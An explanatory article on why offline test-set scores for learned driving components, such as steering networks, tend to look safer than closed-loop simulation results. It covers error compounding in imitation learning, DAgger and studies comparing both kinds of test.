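# Offline and online verification of learned components, and why offline results tend to look safer

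## What do offline and online verification check?

Offline and online verification both check a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Most learned components today are neural networks. In an offline check, the component runs on inputs fixed in advance, which its outputs cannot change. In an online check, its outputs affect its later inputs, either in a simulator or in real operation. Developers usually do the offline check first, but a component that passes it can still fail once its outputs start to affect its inputs. Much of the research on this gap concerns automated driving, where a component's outputs affect how a car moves.

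### One network, two tests

Lane keeping is the usual example. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described a network that turns the image from a single front-facing camera into a steering command. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, had collected about 72 hours of driving and paired each video frame with the steering command the human driver gave at that moment. The driver is the expert, the person or program whose recorded behaviour supplies the training and test data.

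To test such a network offline, a developer sets aside recordings that played no part in training. These form the test set. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, worked with three public steering networks from a competition run by the online school Udacity. The competition's test set holds 5,614 images at 20 frames per second, which is less than five minutes of driving. For each image the network outputs an angle θ̂, the tester compares it with the angle θ that the human chose, and the score is the average size of the difference over all n images, known as the mean absolute error:

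MAE = (|θ₁ − θ̂₁| + |θ₂ − θ̂₂| + … + |θₙ − θ̂ₙ|) / n

Ul Haq and colleagues set the pass mark for this number at 2.5°, the error they calculated would carry the car one metre from the centre of its lane. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h and 2.7 seconds before anyone corrects the mistake, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, so a straight path that is off by 2.5° ends about a metre to the side. The pass mark therefore depends on an assumption about how an error affects a moving car, although no car moves during the test. Engineers call such a test open loop because the network's output doesn't affect the images it receives next. If its angle for image 100 is 2° too far to the left, the average rises slightly, but image 101 still shows the view from where the human had driven.

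For the online test, the developer connects the same network to a simulated car. The simulator renders the view from the car's current position, the network outputs a steering angle, the simulator turns the wheels and moves the car, and the next image shows the road from the new position. In this closed loop, if the angle is 2° too far to the left, the next image is rendered from slightly left of where the car would otherwise have been.

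Online verification also needs a different measure of failure. No human drove through most of the positions that the simulated car reaches, so there is no recorded steering angle to compare with the network's output. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore measured the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane during the run, and counted about one metre or more as a failure. Bojarski and colleagues had also used one metre in their simulator, counting each larger departure as an intervention by an imaginary safety driver. They deducted six seconds per intervention and scored the network by the share of time left, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90% autonomy.

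The two tests thus differ both in how they measure failure and in the situations where they measure it. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position, its heading and the view ahead. Expert states are those that the expert reached, which for a competent driver lie mostly near the middle of the lane. Induced states are those that the system reaches by acting on its own outputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave the distinction its standard notation, in which π* is the expert, π is the network, d(π) is the distribution of states that arise when π is in control, and ℓ(s, π) is the error of π in state s. A test set of recorded driving estimates the average of ℓ(s, π) over states drawn from d(π*), but the average that matters for the running car is over states drawn from d(π).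 Ross and colleagues point out that when the system's dynamics are unknown and complex, nobody can calculate d(π), and the only way to sample from it is to run π.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to current driving benchmarks and concludes that a strong open-loop score supports different claims than a strong closed-loop one.

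Some tests only partly close the loop. NVIDIA's simulator created new views by shifting and rotating frames of recorded video. The network's output affected the simulated car's position, but every other car repeated its recorded motion. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness of such methods in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. When a car swerves towards its neighbour, the neighbour's driver may react, but the altered video shows no reaction. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short driving plans made from recorded scenes, is harder to classify. Its second version adds views from positions near the human driver's path, similar to those a car would encounter if it strayed. But NAVSIM's developers rendered these views in advance, and as *LaWanle* (2026) notes, a model never receives a view that its own plan produced, so NAVSIM is still open loop by the definition above.

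### Two questions in the word "online"

Some sources separate offline from online testing by deployment rather than by the loop. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a widely used survey from 2019, offline testing uses historical data before release, and online testing follows release and includes A/B tests, in which developers split users between an old and a new version. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) also defines the terms by deployment, but it counts tests in a virtual environment as online, even though a developer can run those long before any customer has the product.

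People who work on formal proofs use "offline" and "online" differently. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) calls a verdict offline if an analyst reaches it in advance about every possible execution of a system, and online if it comes from watching one execution as it unfolds. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) calls a monitor offline if it inspects the log after the run has ended.

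Much of the confusion goes away if one asks separately whether the loop is closed and whether the check happens before or during operation.

| | Before operation | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Open loop** | Test-set scoring; proofs about a network alone | Running a network on live images while a human steers |
| **Closed loop** | Closed-loop simulation; closed-loop proofs | Runtime monitoring |

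A log from a deployed car contains the states induced by the version of the network that was driving. When a developer replays the log to a new version, the images are fixed, so the check is open loop.

Offline and online verification support different claims. A good test-set score supports the statistical claim that, in situations like the recorded ones, the network's steering angle is on average within 2.5° of the human's. How far this claim generalizes depends on how well the recordings represent the roads the car will drive on.

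A proof about a network alone covers a whole set of inputs instead of a sample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification problem as a network, a time limit and a property, which combines a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. For the steering network, the input condition might allow every pixel of one recorded image to change slightly in brightness, and the output condition might require the angle to stay within 2° of its original value. A verification tool then proves the property for all such images, finds an image that breaks it, or gives no answer within the time limit. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. A successful proof covers far more images than any test set could hold, but it is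 still an offline check, because a person chose the set of images beforehand and the property does not link each image to the next.

Closed-loop simulation supports the claim that the car stayed in its lane in the scenarios the developer ran, with that simulator's roads, cameras and vehicle physics. It does not cover other scenarios, a limit that closed-loop proofs aim to remove. These proofs rely on reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach from a given range of starting states, and then checks that the set contains no unsafe state. If the system uses a camera, the analyst also needs a mathematical model of what the camera would show in each state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state explicitly in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the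 extent that this model is faithful.

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the system as it runs and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, a simpler and trusted behaviour such as a controlled stop. It supports a claim about the current run so far. Bollig gives a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and unknown. If the requirement is that the car never leaves its lane, one departure makes the verdict false. No finite stretch of good driving can make it true while a later departure is possible, so the monitor outputs "unknown" for as long as the car stays in its lane.

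One product can go through several of these checks. Goff and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, scored their steering networks on 1,500 held-out recordings, then ran them through 24 lane-centring and 20 lane-change scenarios in a simulator. They released two of the networks to users and collected about two months of driving from a group of 500. In the field, they mainly measured the share of time and distance that drivers kept the system on. This is evidence of usefulness more than of safety, because drivers had to supervise the car and take over when necessary.

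### Why the offline check comes first

The main reason is that online testing takes more time and work. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate one scenario on a well-equipped desktop computer, and their roughly 700 scenarios took around 350 hours. Every new version of a network needs its own closed-loop runs because its outputs affect the images it receives, whereas offline tests can reuse one set of recordings for every version. Testers also have to connect the network to the simulator before the first run.

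Offline scores are also easier to repeat. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes open-loop evaluation as inexpensive and reproducible, but treats the scores only as auxiliary indicators because they cannot capture accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), closed-loop driving benchmarks remain expensive and vary considerably from run to run, so researchers keep looking for an offline substitute.

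Online verification on real roads can also be dangerous, while a bad steering angle predicted for a recorded image harms nobody. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one closed-loop driving benchmark, gives safety as the reason closed-loop evaluation stays in simulation. NVIDIA's team tested its network on public roads only after it had performed well in the simulator. On a typical drive, the network steered about 98% of the time.

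The offline check is still useful for screening. A developer can use recordings to find out in minutes whether a network matches the human driver's steering angle on ordinary roads, and a network that cannot is a poor candidate for hours of simulation. But a pass does not show how the car will behave when the network steers it.

### What "optimistic" means

Researchers often call offline results optimistic, and the word has two precise meanings. One compares verdicts case by case. Suppose a developer puts 100 scenarios through both tests, with these invented results:

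| | Stays in lane online | Leaves lane online |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes offline** | 60 | 25 |
| **Fails offline** | 5 | 10 |

The 25 scenarios that pass offline but end in a lane departure are false passes, and the 5 that fail offline although the car stays in its lane are false alarms. Ul Haq and colleagues call an offline test optimistic when false passes outnumber false alarms.

The other meaning is that the success rate is higher offline than in operation. In the table, 85 scenarios pass offline and 65 pass online. The difference of 20 equals the 25 false passes minus the 5 false alarms. The same relation holds for any such table, so the two meanings coincide when both tests use the same scenarios. When the scenarios differ, only the rates can be compared. For example, a developer who reports success on 95% of recorded clips and 80% of road trips has an optimistic offline rate but cannot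 identify any false passes, because no clip corresponds to a particular trip.

Both meanings depend on where the developer sets the pass marks. Lowering the permitted average error from 2.5° to 1° would turn some false passes into correct rejections, and perhaps some correct passes into false alarms. They also depend on the mix of scenarios. If almost every run ends in a lane departure, few safe runs are left to produce false alarms, so even an offline test that errs at random will look optimistic. "False" also means false compared with the online test, which in most studies uses a simulator with faults of its own.

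Offline tests can also rank networks incorrectly, which is a separate problem from overestimating their performance. Suppose two networks score 95% and 90% offline, but 75% and 70% in operation. The offline scores are 20 points too high, but choosing by offline score still selects the better network. If the networks instead score 80% and 70% offline, and 70% and 80% in operation, the average offline score matches the average in operation, but choosing by offline score selects the worse network.

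Offline tests have sometimes ranked driving networks in the wrong order. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) compared versions of a learned driving planner on 10,000 recorded examples, and the basic version had a smaller error than the full version, although the full version had driven far better in closed-loop tests. At comma.ai, the network trained purely on recorded human driving had the lowest offline error of three, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394, but it passed only 5 of the 24 lane-centring scenarios in the simulator, while the other two passed all 24. Neither team set a pass mark for offline error, so false passes cannot be counted.

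## How does a small error grow once a system acts on its own outputs?

Mean absolute error does not measure whether a network's steering errors are all in the same direction, or how the network steers once the car has drifted off its line. Both strongly affect closed-loop driving, so networks with equal offline scores can drive very differently.

### Three networks with the same offline score

Three hypothetical networks are each tested on a recording of a human driving exactly along the middle of a straight lane, and each has a mean absolute error of 1°. The car travels at v = 10 m/s, and its wheelbase L, the distance between the front and rear axles, is 2.7 m. When the front wheels point a small angle δ away from straight ahead, the car's heading ψ changes by vδ/L per second, and its distance y from the middle of the lane changes by vψ per second, with all angles in radians.

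The biased network always steers b = 1° (0.0175 rad) too far to the left. The heading error grows steadily, and the offset grows with the square of the time t:

y = ½ (v²/L) b t² = ½ × (10²/2.7) × 0.0175 × 3² ≈ 2.9 m after 3 seconds

The noisy network makes a fresh, independent error at each of its 20 steps per second, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. If these errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 1° corresponds to a standard deviation σ of 1.25° (0.0219 rad). Many of the errors cancel. With Δt = 0.05 s between steps, the standard deviation of the offset is

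σ_y = (v²/L) σ √(Δt · t³/3) = (10²/2.7) × 0.0219 × √(0.05 × 27/3) ≈ 0.54 m after 3 seconds

The correcting network has the same 1° bias as the biased one, but it also steers back towards the middle, by k = 0.05 rad for each metre of offset and by c rad for each radian of heading error:

δ = b − ky − cψ

The car settles where it runs parallel to the lane (ψ = 0) with its wheels straight (δ = 0), so its final offset is

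y = b/k = 0.0175/0.05 = 0.35 m

The cψ term damps the motion. Without it, the car would weave indefinitely between 0 and 0.7 m from the middle. With c at about 0.73, the car reaches its final offset without overshooting.

| Network | Offline error | Offset after 3 s | Offset after 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 1° | 2.9 m | 11.6 m |
| Noisy (typical run) | 1° | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Correcting | 1° | 0.3 m | 0.35 m |

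A tester could tell the noisy network from the other two by averaging its signed errors, which gives about 0° instead of 1°. But no statistic from this recording can distinguish the biased network from the correcting one, because the human never left the middle of the lane. As a result, y and ψ are zero in every frame, and the two networks output the same angles. Real drivers wander a little, so their recordings contain some information about how a network corrects, but only for offsets no larger than the drivers' own.

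The 2.5° pass mark that Ul Haq and colleagues used is based on the car following a straight path. A persistent error in the front-wheel angle curves the path, so the car leaves its lane sooner than a straight-path calculation would give.

### Why the extra cost can grow with the square of the run

The three networks output continuous angles. The best-known theoretical result concerns a simpler case, in which the network's action at each step either matches the expert's or does not. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for a network trained on expert states then worsens with the square of the length of the run. Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the network disagrees with the expert in a share e of the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

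J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e

The bound follows from comparing two runs that have the same start and the same chance events, one with the expert in control and one with the network. The argument is simplest for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state:

1. Until the network first disagrees with the expert, both runs pass through the same states, so the network adds no cost.
2. Let eᵢ be the chance of a disagreement at step i in the expert's states. These chances average e, so the chance that the first disagreement has happened by any given step is at most e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T = Te.
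3. After the first disagreement, the network may be in states that the expert never visits, and e gives no information about its behaviour there. In the worst case it adds a cost of 1 at every remaining step.
4. The expected extra cost at each step is therefore at most Te, and over T steps at most T × Te = T²e.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps over which that mistake can keep adding to the total loss.

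Take e = 0.001 and T = 1,000. On expert states, a tester expects Te = 1 wrong step per run. Now suppose that mistakes are unrecoverable, so that every step from the first mistake onwards counts as wrong. Step t is then wrong with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, and the expected number of wrong steps in closed loop is

T − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)ᵀ)/e ≈ 368

About 63% of the runs contain a mistake, and those runs average about 580 wrong steps. The bound is 1,000 wrong steps because it is calculated as if every mistake came at the start of the run. Over runs of only 100 steps, the same network would average 0.1 wrong steps offline and 4.9 in closed loop. Making a run ten times as long therefore multiplies offline errors by ten and closed-loop errors by about 75.

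The number of wrong steps can be large even when mistakes aren't permanent. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. The formula fits a task where a second mistake cancels the first. With the same e and T, it gives about 284 wrong steps.

The bound describes the worst case, because step 3 of the argument assumes the worst about everything after the first mistake. A network that steers back after a mistake would do far better, but we can't infer from its error rate on expert states that it will steer back.

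### Training on the states that the network reaches

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that starts from a different measurement. If e is the network's error rate on the states that it induces itself, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTe

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from comparing a run in which the network drives for the first t steps and the expert drives the rest with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The runs differ only in who chooses the action at step t, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the chance that the network and the expert disagree at that step. T such comparisons connect a run driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the network, so the total difference in expected cost is at most uTe.

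The size of u depends on the task. If an expert can undo any single mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and uTe becomes T²e again.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is their method for obtaining a low error rate on induced states. It works in rounds:

1. Train a network on recordings of the expert.
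2. Let the network drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data, train a new network on the whole set, and return to step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the networks has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single network on all the states collected during the rounds. This ε can be larger than the e that an offline test measures, because a small network may imitate the expert well in the middle of the lane but less well once it must also learn what to do near the edge. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function. The simple linear models in the team's experiments meet this condition, but deep networks generally do not.

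In one of those experiments, a linear controller learned to steer a kart in the game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. More laps from the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the controller trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings did not show how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

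DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where the previously predicted letter was the only part of the input that depended on the program's own output. Accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger.

A tester can also use steps 2 and 3 of DAgger to measure the error rate in the states that the system's own actions lead to, if an expert can judge those situations afterwards.

### When the growth is milder or worse

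The quadratic bound holds under weak assumptions. Three later papers add or change assumptions, and their conclusions range from almost no growth to exponential growth.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three regimes, assuming unlimited training data in each. In the easy regime, some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, so training can bring e down to zero and there is no error to compound. In the hard regime, no setting reproduces the expert exactly, and the network can also reach states that the expert never visits. The extra cost can then reach T²e unless the expert labels new states.

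Between these lies what they call the "Goldilocks" regime. The network still cannot reproduce the expert, but the expert visits every state that the network reaches, if only rarely. Let C be the largest factor by which any state is more common under the network than under the expert. The error rate on induced states is then at most Ce, and substituting this into the bound for induced states gives an extra cost of at most

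min(uTCe, T²e)

With e = 0.001, T = 1,000, u = 1 and C = 20, the limit is 20 instead of 1,000. An expert who sometimes drifts and corrects can therefore supply more useful recordings than one who never leaves the middle of the lane. In this regime, a developer with a simulator can in principle also remove the factor C by giving more weight during training to the expert states that the network visits most.

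Spencer and colleagues also ran plain imitation on seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert runs each. On most of them the learner came close to the expert. For a simulated walking robot, for example, the learner scored 5,349 points and the expert 5,496. They concluded that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and that the compounding engineers observe in real systems cannot be seen in them. Their example of such compounding is a car that receives its previous action as an input. In recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so a network that copies its last action scores very well on the recordings but keeps braking once it has braked by mistake.

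Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, counted mistakes per run instead of per step. Let ρ be the chance that the network disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, ρ is the same whether the expert or the network is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The network's extra cost is then at most Rρ, where R is the largest possible total cost of a run.

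This agrees with the older bound, because ρ can be as large as Te and R as large as T. The new part concerns how small ρ becomes with training. The team analysed the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network for assigning a low probability to the expert's action. With n complete expert runs, the extra cost is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of candidate networks and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The length of the run does not appear in this formula. Longer runs offer more chances for a mistake, but they also contain more training data per run.

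The result requires that one candidate matches the expert exactly, that the same network acts at every step, and that R does not increase with the length of the run, T. If each step can cost up to 1, R equals T and the extra cost grows linearly. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of expert runs needed can again grow with the square of their length. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not increase with longer runs. But the walking robot is among the tasks Spencer and colleagues consider too easy to show compounding, so this is weak evidence about harder problems. Foster and colleagues expect training with an expert in the loop to have practical benefits that their assumptions leave out.

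Counting disagreements per run also gives a stricter offline test. If a network takes the expert's action at every step in 99% of held-out runs, and those runs are representative, only about 1% of its closed-loop runs should contain any disagreement. The test works for a program that chooses among a few moves. But a steering network never matches a human's angle exactly, so every run contains a disagreement, ρ is 1, and the bound gives no useful limit.

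Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied systems that seem forgiving because the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with no control input and under the expert's control. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the learner sees only expert runs and does not know how the system responds to its actions. On some problems of this kind, despite the systems' stability, every smooth, deterministic learner has an error in operation that exceeds the error achievable on expert data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

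The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings contain too little information to show which system is real. A learner that always outputs zero would be safe in both systems, but it would imitate neither expert. A learner that imitates well makes one of the systems unstable, and its small errors then multiply from step to step.

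There are several ways around this result. Simple imitation is enough if the expert's runs cover the possible states widely enough. On a system built to be difficult, diffusion policies, which generate actions by a random process, accumulated less error than ordinary imitation. Committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further. Knowing the system's dynamics would also help, at least in principle. But if the system may be unstable by itself, no method that learns only from expert recordings avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.

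These statements concern the hardest problems in a class and do not show that typical robots behave this way. A car on a straight road lies between the stable and unstable cases. With the wheels straight, an offset neither fades nor grows by itself, and a small fixed heading error carries the car sideways at a constant rate. This is why the biased network's offset grew with the square of time rather than exponentially.

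### A test on ordinary turns

Theory does not settle which of these conditions hold for current driving models. *LaWanle*, a November 2026 study by researchers at Southeast University and the carmaker Chery, examined this question using 269 left and right turns of about 90°. The turns come from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators that render realistic camera views from reconstructions of real drives.

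The offline comparison used 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30° within four seconds. A plan succeeded if it completed at least half of the driver's turn in the right direction, stayed on the road, and avoided collisions, wrong-way driving and red-light violations. Four models (WA-JEPA, DrivoR, garage and AutoVLA) succeeded on 86 to 95% of the samples. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule that ignored red-light violations, the same models succeeded on between 9 and 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator. Replays of the recorded human drives succeeded on 88 to 100%.

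The study used different turns offline and in closed loop, so it can compare rates but cannot count false passes. Some of the difference also comes from easy offline samples. In about half of them, the car was already turning when the plan began, and nearly every model continued the motion. The choice of simulator matters too, since the 9% in AlpaSim and the 68% in HUGSIM are both results for WA-JEPA.

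Other results are more direct evidence of feedback. Within junctions, when garage planned from positions on the human driver's path, the point two seconds ahead on its plan lay more than a metre from that path in 2 to 3% of frames. When it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving, the figure was 12%. Traffic explains little of the failure, because in nine of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle. Most of the models also did much better on straight roads than in turns. WA-JEPA, DrivoR, garage and a model trained by the researchers passed 33 to 56% of the turns on Odyssey but 87 to 91% of straight stretches of the same length.

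#### Accumulation or failure to recover

A car can leave the road in closed loop for two reasons, and the phrase "compounding error" tends to cover both. Small errors may add up over a long approach until the car is far off its line, as happens to the biased network. Or the network may correct too little when the car is only slightly off and a competent driver would recover easily. The team distinguished the two by starting each HUGSIM turn in eight slightly different ways. In six of the starts, the car was 25 m before the junction and was either shifted half a metre to one side, rotated 3° one way or the other, or made 1 m/s faster or slower. The other two were unshifted starts at 25 m and 40 m.

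For most models, between 23 and 41% of the turns were ones the model passed from some starts and failed from others. For AutoVLA the share was 69%. Most failing runs reached the junction no further off course than the passing runs, which suggests that errors accumulating on the approach were not the cause. The models had largely removed the added heading and speed errors by 10 m before the junction. At that point, four in five starts pointed within 2° of the passing starts for the same turn, and two in five of those still failed.

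The team then paired failing and passing runs of the same turn and found that the runs diverged while the car was turning. Before the junction, the failing run had the larger heading error in 42 to 63% of pairs, which is close to chance. Five metres into the junction, it had the larger error in 82%.

Accumulated error explains part of the result for some models. Failing runs of UniAD and the researchers' own model tended to enter the junction further to one side, and AutoVLA's runs differed along the whole approach.

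To test whether a small heading error could cause a failure, the team rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry on turns that a model otherwise passed:

| Change at the entry | garage | Researchers' model | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 4° towards the inside of the turn | 3 of 17 failed | 5 of 27 failed | 0 of 44 failed |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 failed | 0 of 26 failed | 14 of 44 failed |
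| Moved 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 failed | 1 of 54 failed | 0 of 88 failed |

A heading error of 4° in the harmful direction caused between a fifth and a third of these turns to fail. The harmful direction differs between models, so the experiment does not reveal one common defect. The 5 cm shift shows that interrupting the simulation is harmless, but it is a weak comparison for position errors because a car pointing 4° off course moves 5 cm sideways after only 0.7 m of driving.

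In a related test, the team replaced the model's plan for half a second inside the junction with one aimed 1.8 m too far towards the inside of the turn, then returned control to the model. This left the car rotated by 3 to 6° and displaced sideways by at most 10 cm. Garage then failed 6 of 16 turns and the researchers' model failed 11 of 27. None of either model's first plans after control returned steered back.

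The reverse experiment started from failed turns. Before each plan reached the controller, the team rotated it to correct for the car's current heading error relative to the human path. The median rotation was 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns: 7 of 10 for garage and 9 of 19 for the researchers' model on AlpaSim, and 20 of 42 across three models on Odyssey. Rotating by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3 (0, 2 and 1, respectively). Also correcting the sideways offset rescued no more turns. The correction requires the human path, which no model has in operation, so it can only be used for diagnosis.

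These results resemble the difference between the biased and the correcting network. The models could plan a turn, and many of their failures disappeared when someone else supplied a heading correction of a degree or two. The results also conflict with one part of the usual account, in which a network fails because it has drifted far from anything in its training data. In failed turns, the median distance from the human path at the first wrong plan was 0.23 to 0.52 m, depending on the simulator. In turns without incident, the median distance was larger, at 0.81 to 0.86 m. The car's position alone therefore does not show whether a turn is going wrong.

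The study tested the rotations and corrections on only a few models and a few dozen turns each, and half of the failed turns still failed after the heading correction. Capping the entry speed at the human driver's fixed 5 of the 17 turns that the researchers' model had failed, compared with 1 of 20 for a placebo change, so excessive speed may also contribute.

#### What closed-loop training changed

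If the system fails because its training data lacks examples of corrections, training it on the states its own actions lead to should help. The researchers retrained 5% of the parameters of the lane-keeping network in openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which was not designed for turns at junctions. They trained it first on recorded human driving and then with a form of DAgger in the AlpaSim simulator, where a program with access to the map labelled each state with a path back to the lane.

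| Simulator | Original network | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 19% | 76% |
| Odyssey | 11% | 56% |
| HUGSIM | 3% | 47% |

On AlpaSim, the offline stage raised the pass rate from 19 to 51%, and the closed-loop stage then raised it to 76%. Not all of the second increase comes from training on induced states, since that stage also added other samples and a rule-based speed program. Removing the speed program hardly changed the pass rate for turns, but removing the labelled states from the network's own driving lowered it by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three simulators. This is good evidence that induced states matter and that what the network learns from them carries over to simulators it wasn't trained in. It also shows that ordinary recordings of turns were more useful to a network that had never learned to turn.

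The team then added more recovery examples by pushing the car off its line at junctions and labelling the way back. The retrained network handled 23 of 27 deliberate pushes, against 14 for a control trained equally long without the new data. But it passed no more turns when it drove by itself, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower than the control's.

One reason was that the network had learned to find its way back by following the navigation route instead of the road in the image. When the team shifted the route by 1.75 m, the network's plan moved by 38% of that distance, about twice as much as the control's. Odyssey supplies a coarse route that often lies outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the network had driven cleanly before the extra training, it now managed 2 with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one. Shifting the route at random during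 training reduced this dependence, but most of the apparent gain on Odyssey came from training for longer.

Testing a network by deliberately pushing the car can therefore also make the network look safer than it is. The network passed such a test but still failed in the states that its own driving produced, where the error arises together with a particular view, speed and route.

### Plans that a car cannot follow

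Some of the difference between offline and closed-loop results comes from plans that a car cannot follow, not from compounding errors. Many driving models output a plan as a list of waypoints, which are target positions at fixed time intervals, and a separate controller turns these into steering and acceleration. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, point out that a plan can be close to the human path on average and still be too jagged for a car to follow. In HUGSIM, 44% of VaVAM's waypoints and 16% of UniAD's broke a limit on acceleration, turning or jerk.

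The team wrote a program that smooths each plan while keeping its endpoint, without retraining the model. Smoothing changed the average distance to the human path by about 3 cm, but VaVAM's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 and UniAD's from 27.8 to 37.3. The original VaVAM plans were also closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m) than in runs the car completed (2.0 m).

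*LaWanle* found similar kinks in UniAD's plans, but they were equally common in turns the model passed and turns it failed. The two findings are compatible because the closed-loop score that Zhang and colleagues used covers comfort, collisions and progress over whole routes, whereas the model can pass a turn in *LaWanle* no matter how roughly the car drives it.

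## What happened when the same networks were tested both ways?

Ul Haq and colleagues tested three steering networks offline and online in 90 simulated scenarios each. The two results differed in 152 of the 270 cases, and in 150 of those the network passed offline but failed online. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison with a modified method and found that the two tests mostly agree. The two studies disagree largely about which images to use when measuring the offline error.

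### Three networks in 90 scenarios

The three networks from the Udacity competition are Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. Autumn uses optical flow, the apparent motion between successive frames, in the lower half of the image. Chauffeur also uses cropped images, but takes the previous 100 into account. Komanda uses whole images and also takes earlier ones into account. On the competition's recorded test drive, their mean absolute errors were about 0.9°, 1.4° and 1.0°, well within the 2.5° limit.

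The team ran both tests in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Each scenario consisted of values for 32 attributes, such as road shape, weather, lane markings and the car's headlights. The team used 90 scenarios, enough for every possible pair of attribute values to occur together at least once.

For the offline test, the expert was the simulator itself, which had exact data on the road's course. It steered the car and recorded the images with its steering angles. Each network then predicted an angle for every recorded image. For the online test, the network steered the car through the same scenario.

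Because the networks had been trained on real video, the team first checked whether they were similarly accurate on simulated images. They generated 100 scenarios resembling the competition's sunny roads and matched 92 of them to stretches of the real drive with similar steering angles. The average difference between a network's errors on the simulated and real stretches was 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2.0° for Chauffeur. In a third of the pairs, Chauffeur's two errors were more than 2.5° apart, and the error on the simulated images was always larger. The team judged the simulated images good enough for testing all three networks.

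### The results

With the pass marks of 2.5° offline and about a metre online, the verdicts were as follows:

| Network | Passed both | False pass | False alarm | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |
| All | 44 | 150 | 2 | 74 |

The offline and online verdicts differed in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. Both false alarms were borderline, with offline errors of 2.6° and 2.7° and cars that strayed 1.00 m and 1.04 m. Both roads were short, and the team concluded that the cars would have drifted further on longer ones. An earlier conference version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), covered Autumn and Chauffeur in 50 scenarios each and had no false alarms.

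In one of the false passes, the network's error stayed below 1° in every image of the recording, but the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane when the network steered. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute such cases to small errors that accumulate, like those of the biased network in the previous section.

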